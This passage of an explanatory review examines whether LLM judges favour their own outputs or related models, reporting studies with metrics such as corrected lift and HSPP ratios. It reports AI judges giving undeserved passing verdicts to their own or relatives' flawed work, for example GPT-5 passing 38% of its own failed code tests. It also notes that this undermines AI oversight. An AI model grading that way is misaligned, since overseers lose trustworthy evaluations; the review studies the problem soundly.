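where strength is how well the family does with all the judges on average, and affinity is any further support from this particular judge.

The naive gap in the table below is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families, so it partly reflects how strong the family's answers are. The corrected lift instead subtracts the other judges' support for the same family, as in the earlier comparison of the Yi and Qwen judges. This removes the effect of the family's strength.

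| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Naive gap | Corrected lift, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |

The naive gap mostly tracks quality. Its correlation with a standard estimate of each family's ability was 0.95, compared with −0.24 for the corrected lift. All four corrected lifts were positive, averaging 6.7 points.

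The lift slightly overstates how much a judge adds to its own family in each comparison. When the Yi judge compares Qwen with Yi, any favour towards Yi lowers its support for Qwen, which makes the Qwen judge's support for Qwen look higher. If all four judges favour their own families equally, the lift is four-thirds of the extra support each gives. An average lift of 6.7 points then means that each judge adds about 5 points per comparison.

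This design needs no reference labels, which saves money, but it shows only that judges' disagreements are related to model family, not which judge is right. A Qwen judge might rate Qwen's answers higher because of real merits that other judges miss.

Awuni and colleagues used human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to check whether better answers explained the family effect. Adding those verdicts to a regression did not reduce the effect (its coefficient was 0.370 before and 0.382 after). This counts against a simple explanation based on quality, but the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they labelled, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

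Poor judgement can distort this measure too. A Yi judge that chose at random would give every family 50%. Because the other judges gave Yi 42.1%, this random judge would show a lift of 7.9 points without favouring any family. The real Yi judge's lift was 7.6 points. Ties have a similar effect, because they pull support towards 50% and so raise the apparent lift of a weak family. The researchers counted a comparison as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, which happened in 53.4% of the Yi judge's comparisons and 78.8% of the Gemma judge's.

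The same effect lowers the apparent lift of a strong family, so it can't explain Qwen's lift. A Qwen judge that chose at random would give Qwen 50%, less than the 54.4% from the other judges, but the actual Qwen judge gave it 62.0%. If all four judges were equally noisy, the distortion would cancel in the average, so the average is more trustworthy than the figures for single families.

The average lift also stayed positive in further tests. It was 6.6 points when smaller judges from the same families regraded some of the answers. The lifts for Gemma and Yi remained clear, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero. Across 72 other ways of running the analysis, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

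### Why absolute scores need a second subtraction

Awuni and colleagues could ignore how severe each judge was because they compared answers in pairs, and no judge can prefer both answers in a pair. A judge that grades responses one at a time can be lenient towards every model, and the corrected lift would then count that leniency as favouritism.

The remedy is to measure the judge's leniency on other families and subtract it. This is the difference of differences:

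D = (judge's rating of its own family − other judges' rating of that family) − (judge's rating of other families − other judges' rating of those families).

For harm rates, a negative D means that the judge is more lenient towards its own family than its general severity would predict.

In the invented example from the first section, the judge A-large lowered its own family's harm rates by an average of ten points and graded models B and C accurately. Suppose it also becomes stricter and adds five points to every rate.

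| | A's family | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A-large's average harm rate | 20% | 30% |
| Other judges' average harm rate | 25% | 25% |
| Gap | −5 points | +5 points |

The first gap alone suggests a favour of only five points, because A-large's strictness offsets half of it. Subtracting the second gap gives the true amount, −5 − 5 = −10 points. If the other judges also favour their own families, their ratings will distort the second gap, so it is safer to leave each judge's ratings of its own family out of the comparison average.

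Researchers often make the same correction with a regression that has one term for each judge, one for each rated model, and one for cases where the two match. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, applied this method to acceptable/unacceptable verdicts from Claude, Gemini and GPT judges. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call responses from their own family unacceptable.

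Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, show how much difference the correction can make. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen them.

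In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Much of this reflected quality, since most other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers controlled for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's sets, self-preference averaged 0.18 points.

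Even that result depended on two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. A further analysis of all ten judges found large differences between them, so the near-zero average does not show that every judge was fair. The result also can't rule out favouritism towards a familiar writing style, because no judge graded prose.

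The influence of those two judges points to a limit of the difference of differences, which assumes that a severe or lenient judge shifts every rating by the same amount. A judge with the same error rates for every family often shifts ratings by different amounts. Suppose a judge catches only 60% of harmful responses from any family and never flags a harmless one, while the other judges are perfect. If the true harm rate is 30% for its own family and 10% for the others, it reports 18% and 6%. Its gaps from the other judges are −12 and −4 points, so D is −8 points even though it treats every family alike.

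With some reference labels, a tester can avoid this problem by comparing error rates directly. The tester would check whether the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate differ between its own family and others, then compare those differences with other judges'. Unlike a single harm rate, this also shows whether apparent favour comes from missed harm or from fewer false alarms.

### Do the results about wrong answers and relatives conflict?

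Roytburg and colleagues found that most self-preference disappears under a proper control, while Awuni and colleagues, using a different proper control, found a clear preference in all four families. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Roytburg and colleagues tested how judges treat their own answers when those answers are worse than a rival's. Awuni and colleagues tested how judges treat answers from related models, whether good or bad, and no judge saw its own answers.

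The percentages also have different baselines. The 90% reduction is measured from a raw rate that includes every wrong choice a confused judge makes in its own favour. The 6.7-point lift already excludes the support that other judges gave the same answers. After the subtractions in both studies, an average of several points remains in each, though the two averages are on different scales.

The studies by Roytburg and colleagues and by Awuni and colleagues agree best on general instructions, which both included. On these, Roytburg and colleagues still found a significant excess of 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Awuni and colleagues tested models from the same series.

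One result from Roytburg and colleagues is some evidence against a strong family preference. Their control answers included some from the judge's relatives. If judges favoured those answers too, removing them should have noticeably increased the excess, but it rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 points on average. However, relatives supplied only some of the controls, and many of the tasks were mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, where a shared style may matter less than in open-ended answers. Judges could therefore favour relatives in open-ended grading but do so only weakly elsewhere. Researchers could test this directly by having judges from several families grade equally bad answers that relatives and unrelated models gave to the same open-ended questions.

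## Do written criteria prevent the bias?

Much of the favouritism described so far arose when judges decided which answer was better overall, which is a largely subjective question. A safety judge usually gets a policy or a list of criteria and reports whether the response violates it. If the criteria determine the verdict, it shouldn't matter which model wrote the response.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether written criteria prevent the bias by having twelve models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) use them to grade their own and one another's outputs. Many models still favoured their own outputs, even when a program could check the criteria. Others showed no bias or graded their own outputs more harshly, depending on the task.

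### The HSPP ratio

A judge can only be too generous on a criterion that the rated model has failed. Let O(J, G) be the share of model G's failed criteria that judge J wrongly marks as met. The Harmful Self-Preference Propensity ratio, or HSPP ratio, divides this share for the judge's own outputs by the average share for models from other families:

HSPP ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over all models G outside J's family.

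A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other families' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio below 1 means the judge is harder on itself. General leniency raises both shares, so it doesn't count as favouritism. To measure family preference, Pombal and colleagues replace the judge's own share in the numerator with the share for other models in its family.

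"Harmful" here refers to undeserved favour, not to dangerous content. For safety verdicts, the two shares would be miss rates.

### Results on three sets of criteria

Two of the three benchmarks have answer keys. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the judges had to decide whether each model's code would pass particular tests. The researchers used 177 problems with 5,685 tests. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, many of which call for judgement. The table gives each judge's HSPP ratio for its own outputs, with 95% intervals.

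| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) | 1.54 (1.38 to 1.73) | 1.16 (1.14 to 1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.11) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) | 1.10 (1.08 to 1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91 to 1.20) | 1.17 (1.14 to 1.20) | 0.80 (0.79 to 0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.27) | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.38) | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.73) |
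| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.20) | 2.21 (2.03 to 2.42) | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93 to 1.15) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 1.06 (1.04 to 1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) | 1.12 (1.07 to 1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) | 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64) |
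| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88 to 1.44) | 1.71 (1.57 to 1.85) | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01) |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but the researchers count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 failed just 32 of the IFEval instructions and wrongly passed itself on 7 of them, so its interval is very wide.

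Some judges also had little room to show favouritism on IFEval. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of other families' failures, so even if it had passed all of its own, the ratio between the two rates would have been only 1.04. It was still 89% accurate because the models had followed most of the instructions.

### How an accurate judge gets a ratio of 20

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests (128 of 337), but on average only 1.9% of the failed tests of models from other families. This ratio of about 20 is so large mainly because GPT-5 made very few mistakes about unrelated models. Its 128 mistakes in its own favour barely affected its overall accuracy because they were only about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts.

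The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much a judge distorts scores. GPT-5 failed only 5.9% of the tests, so wrongly passing 38% of those failures raised its apparent pass rate by 2.3 points. If it had treated its own failures like those of other families, the rise would have been 0.1 points. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of only 1.34, but it failed 37% of the tests. It wrongly passed 78% of its own failures, compared with 58% of other families' failures, and this difference was worth about 7 points on its pass rate. (These figures leave out successful tests that the judges wrongly marked as failed.)

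GPT-5's interval is also probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it as if the tests were independent, but each problem had about 32 tests. A judge that overlooks one bug may misjudge many tests of the same program, so the 128 mistakes could come from far fewer programs.

A more basic objection is that GPT-5 was the best programmer in the group, so its remaining bugs may have been harder to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among programs graded with 50% to 70% accuracy, but GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures among those graded with 80% to 90% accuracy. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 among programs graded with 50% to 60% accuracy, though it was higher among easier programs.

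In a stricter check, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.1 to 12.8, from 209 tests) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (6.5 to 39.0, from 247 tests). Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the twentyfold ratio. But two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5's may still have been subtler.

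The GPT judges also favoured each other. GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, was 11.9 (9.9 to 14.3). GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5 was 9.0 (7.8 to 10.3), higher than its ratio for its own programs. Subtle bugs in the programs GPT-5 wrote could have contributed to this ratio too. The two Claude judges had ratios of 1.6 and 1.7 for each other.

### Medical criteria and scores

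HealthBench has no answer key for these outputs, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family. Each family therefore helped set the standard for its own outputs, which can hide bias. When the researchers left the judge's family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67.

Five judges had ratios below 1. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of other families' failures. For some judges, whether the ratio was above or below 1 depended on which models the researchers used for comparison. When they used only models of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. The Llama judges' ratios stayed below 1 in both comparisons.

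The researchers measured how much this affected scores by taking the difference between each judge's score for a model and the reference score. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove its general severity. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself was almost unchanged, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1 points.

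A shift this large can create a gap between two equally good models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B had almost the same reference score, 57.2 and 57.1. As a judge, Gemma 3 4B overrated the Gemma model by 8.5 points and underrated the Qwen model by 2.1, which put them more than 10 points apart. Few testers would choose such a weak judge for an important comparison, but the 4.6 points GPT-5 added to its own score could also decide a close one. In this study, they only widened GPT-5's existing 8-point lead over the next model.

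The ratio and the score shift can also indicate opposite biases. GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B was 1.37, which indicates favour, but GPT-5 scored that model 1.5 points too low. The ratio does not account for errors that count against a model or for how many criteria the model failed.

### Which criteria leave most room for favour

Some HealthBench criteria, such as "Is overly verbose", are negative, meaning that a response loses points if it meets them. A judge favours a response on a negative criterion by wrongly reporting that the fault is absent. The usual safety question, "Is this response harmful?", has the same form.

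Pombal and colleagues ran a regression on about 212,000 verdicts to test which kinds of criteria increased self-preference. Negative criteria increased it slightly. The extra odds of an undeserved favourable verdict on a judge's own output were 1.08 times as high as on positive criteria (1.01 to 1.16). The topic of the criteria mattered more. Compared with criteria that had no topic label, the figure was 2.15 (1.18 to 3.9) for emergency referrals, such as whether a response sends someone to hospital when it should. It was 6.5 for communication, but that estimate is very uncertain (1.1 to 38). The researchers warn that their method makes all these intervals slightly too narrow.

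Emergency referrals are a safety matter, so the result gives some reason to expect bias in safety grading too. But the criteria covered medical advice rather than harmful requests, and the result is an average across judges that differed widely.

### Does the grading format matter?

Pombal and colleagues also compared the three grading formats on IFEval, using only open-weight models to limit costs. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than when judges graded one response at a time. Direct scoring and yes/no verdicts on criteria produced similar levels of bias. Asking about all the criteria at once produced slightly less bias than asking about each one separately.

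The judges received the same criteria in every format, so the experiment shows that grading responses separately helps, but not that written criteria do. It suggests that a safety judge grading responses one at a time may show less self-preference than pairwise studies have found.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this more directly by having medical judges rank answers with and without a rubric. Seven of the eight judges still showed self-preference without the rubric, and removing it did not weaken the effect. This counts against the idea that judges favoured their own answers because those answers fit the criteria. It is weaker evidence that criteria offer no protection, since that depends on whether the bias grew without the rubric.

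More reasoning did not help judges apply the criteria impartially either. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with reasoning set to low, medium or high, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Part of that rise may come from fewer mistakes about other models, which shrink the ratio's denominator. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

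### How consistently do judges apply safety policies?

Written criteria can limit favouritism only if judges apply them consistently, and three studies of safety grading found that judges often do not. These studies are not evidence of family bias, because their main results do not compare ratings of models from different families.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges to grade responses on six yes/no criteria, including safety, refusal and adequate warnings. On responses to requests about violence and other overt harms, the judges agreed fairly well about safety, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.60 out of 1. On 300 responses about regulated matters, such as credit decisions, the score was −0.04, no better than chance. The judges still gave the same safety verdict 74% of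 the time, because most of them called nearly everything safe.

The instructions listed advice in regulated fields as a possible reason to call a response unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe for that reason, while most other judges did not. So wording that looks precise can still leave the main decision to the judge. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a bare prediction that a woman's credit score was between 700 and 750, but called the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked an explanation or disclaimer.

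Every response in this study came from GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the judges, so the results cannot separate self-preference from general severity or leniency.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had LLM judges label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and changed the policy while keeping the actions the same. Some rewrites changed only the policy's wording, for example by moving an exception to the start of a rule, and three human annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers also ran the original prompt three times to measure this noise and subtract it.

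Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond the noise, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Changing the sentence structure affected 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts. Rewording had little extra effect on GPT-5.4 mini, but the model changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the prompt was identical. Equivalent wording caused no extra changes in the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, although it too gave inconsistent verdicts on some clear cases.

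Verdicts changed with the strictness of the policy, as they should. Under the strict version, sharing user data was unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, it was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if it caused significant harm. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 71% of DeepSeek's, almost all from unsafe to safe. Two testers who made the same policy change but used different judges could therefore see very different drops in measured harm. If one judge graded every model, the policy change would bias the comparison only if it affected verdicts on some families' outputs more than on others'.

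The length of a policy also affects judges' verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and a simplified version of OpenAI's 57 rules for model behaviour. The judges assessed each rule on its own and as part of the full list. For each judge, the results differed by a statistically significant amount on between 65% and 79% of the rules, and the judge almost always found fewer violations when it saw the full list.

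In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the model gave a dose and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57 rules. Requiring judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

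Liao and colleagues had no answer key, so the more lenient verdicts were not necessarily wrong. Many of the largest differences concerned style, such as whether a response was warm or concise. Asking about each rule separately also creates more chances for false alarms. If a judge answered 57 separate questions about each conversation and wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time on each, with independent errors, it would find at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations. A tester who switches from one long policy to separate questions may therefore see every model's harm rate rise, and would need reference labels for each family to know whether the comparison had become fairer.

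## Why would a judge favour its own family?

Some judges favour their own outputs, or those of related models, even when they grade against written criteria. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the judge recognises its own writing, it finds that writing easy to predict, it makes the same mistakes as related models, or those models were trained on text it generated.

The choice of judge depends on the cause of the bias. If a judge favours only text that it recognises as its own, a tester can avoid the problem by never letting a model grade itself. But if a judge passes errors that it would also make, it may favour models from other developers that make the same errors.

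### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries. Each model had written one summary in each pair it saw, and another model or a person had written the other. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

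The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, fell on the same line, so training seemed to raise preference only when it also raised recognition.

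Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. One problem is that the training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the preference test then asked it to choose from similar pairs. The model may have learned to choose its own summary whatever the question.

Preference could also make a model appear to recognise its own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues, which used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. When asked which answer was theirs, models picked the one that seemed best. If a model prefers its own text for some other reason and picks whichever text it prefers, it will appear to recognise its own work.

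The same doubt applies to a newer result from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On the programming tests, the judges' HSPP ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they claimed and 0.72 for those they did not. So the judges were too generous only to the programs they claimed, but they may have claimed those programs because the code looked correct. The gap was much smaller on IFEval, where the ratio was 1.16 for claimed outputs and 1.09 for unclaimed ones.

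Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found little sign of self-recognition. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. All ten then read every text and tried to pick its author from a list. Their accuracy was about 10% to 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only four or five of the models ever named themselves as the author.

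However, the models guessed that a GPT or Claude model had written the text 94% of the time for the short texts and 97.7% for the longer ones, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated high-quality text with these families.

A simpler yes/no question ("did you write this?") produced no better results. Average accuracy was 82% on short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% a model would have scored by always answering no.

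The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Panickssery and colleagues got their main results by showing models pairs of texts, while Bai and colleagues showed them one text at a time. When Panickssery and colleagues tried single summaries, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree. Safety judges usually grade single responses, the format in which models are worst at identifying their own text.

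Self-recognition also does not easily explain family preference. No judge in the study by Awuni and colleagues saw its own text, yet all four favoured their families. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that medical judges favoured their relatives' answers about as much as their own. The poor results on naming authors give little direct support for the possibility that judges mistake a relative's text for their own.

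### Can a judge respond to text without naming its author?

A judge may be unable to identify its own writing and still process it differently from other text. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three open-weight models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Average accuracy was below 50% for each model. However, each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, differed between its own texts and those by others. The researchers used this difference to correct the models' answers, which raised average accuracy to 83%, 66% and 88%.

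The information was therefore present inside the models even though it rarely showed in their answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found further evidence of it, as chat models predicted what came next with more confidence after reading their own text than after reading another model's. This held even when all the models wrote as pirates or scientists, so it did not depend on their usual chat persona.

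Neither result shows that this information affects grading. A model's activations also differ between texts about cooking and texts about law, but that doesn't necessarily make a judge favour one over the other.

A more direct test is to change the stated author and leave the text alone. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored their own outputs 5.16 on average when they were labelled correctly and 4.60 when they were labelled as another model's. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and familiarity cannot explain it because the outputs were identical. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) likewise found that models rate an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

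Other label experiments gave weaker or opposite results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name. On a second set, swapping the labels made no clear difference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing who wrote each text reduced self-preference by about 8%, although explicit recognition should have increased it.

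These experiments suggest that some judges use information about authorship when a tester supplies it. Careful testers leave the author's name out, and the experiments do not show that judges then work out who the author is.

### Finding the text easy to predict

The familiarity explanation needs no notion of authorship. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Researchers summarise how predictable a text is to a model by its perplexity:

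perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the actual tokens a typical probability of one in two, and a perplexity of 4 means one in four. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, because it was generated by choosing tokens to which the model assigned high probability. If judges give higher marks to text they can predict easily, they will tend to favour their own outputs and similar text.

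Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations for which people had already chosen the better of two answers. Four of six open models (two Vicuna models, Koala and oasst-pythia) favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than the human voters did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This fits the familiarity explanation, under which authorship should make no difference once predictability is accounted for.

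GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred it, but chose the rival's in only 42.5% of the cases where people preferred the rival's. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they could not include it in this analysis or check whether familiarity explained the gap. Oasst-pythia, one of the four models that favoured predictable text, tended to underrate its own answers, so a model can favour predictable text without favouring itself.

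Awuni and colleagues extended the test from a judge's own text to text from other models in its family. Their judges gave tokens in same-family answers an average log-probability of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families.

The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much an answer benefited from coming from the judge's family, controlling for strength, style and length. The family coefficient was 0.299, which means a family tie raised the odds in an answer's favour by about 35%. When they also controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds, but remained statistically significant.

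This is an association, and the researchers warn that it doesn't prove familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Something else, such as a shared standard for what a good answer contains, could make an answer from the judge's own family both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. In this kind of regression, coefficients can also change when a researcher adds a variable that explains none of the original effect. The researchers also measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer. They suggest an experiment that would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

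Other evidence suggests that perplexity is at most part of the cause. Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs in the most predictable quarter for each judge. On the programming tests, the judges' self-preference ratio was still 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61), though it was close to 1 on the other two benchmarks.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preferences, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in those preferences. The study compared answers in different languages, and the judge tended to favour English over Chinese even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

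### Making the same mistakes

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgement. If it would have given the same wrong answer as the rated model, it has no basis for marking that answer wrong.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a model from another family answers 60 correctly, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those, and the judge approves only the answers that match its own, it approves 55 + 9 = 64 answers, four more than the model got right. If an equally accurate model from the judge's own family shares 12 of the 15 wrong answers, the judge approves 67. The model from the judge's family scores three points higher, although the judge applies the same rule to both.

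*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share wrong answers, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

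This overlap was larger between related models. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

Kim and colleagues then marked the other models using one model's answers as the key, much as in the example above. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models that were more accurate. But no model read or graded another's response in this test, and a real judge might notice an error in another model's reasoning that it would have made itself.

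Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used real judges. Nine of them marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each rated model from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

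similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

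Models similar to the judge are often accurate, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for the rated model's accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. This is better evidence than Kim and colleagues' simulated marking, but it is still observational. Models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions only partly controls for the quality of free-text answers.

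Shared mistakes produce family bias only if models from the same family share more of them than models from different families do. Pombal and colleagues looked at programming tests that every rated model had failed and found that judges from five families still tended to wrongly mark the same ones as passed. These mistakes were shared across families, so they raise every model's scores. The small effect of a shared developer on one of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards also suggests that most shared error has little to do with family.

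A safety judge could make this kind of mistake about harm. If a developer's training led its models to treat some harmful medical advice as harmless, those models would give the advice and a judge from the same family would pass it. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested this, because they used questions with right and wrong answers.

### Learning from the same text

The fourth explanation concerns how the rated model learned to write. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues studied how a judge grades a "student", a model trained on answers that the judge or a related model wrote.

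The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. To limit earlier influence from other chat models, they started from versions of the smaller models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. When copies trained by different teachers were matched against each other, both teachers judged their answers to two sets of open-ended questions.

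For each student, the preference leakage score takes the win rate that its own teacher gives it and compares this with the average of the two teachers' win rates:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate.

The score is the average of this excess across the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, the score is 20%.

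With Mistral students, the average score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6%, which is equivalent to each teacher giving its own student about 62% of the wins. The average was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with averages of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the three pairs in the same order.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through training, or both can belong to the same family. To test inheritance, they trained a Mistral model on the judge's answers and had it write the training data for a second Mistral model, which the judge then graded. The table gives the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison.

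| How the judge is related to the author of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

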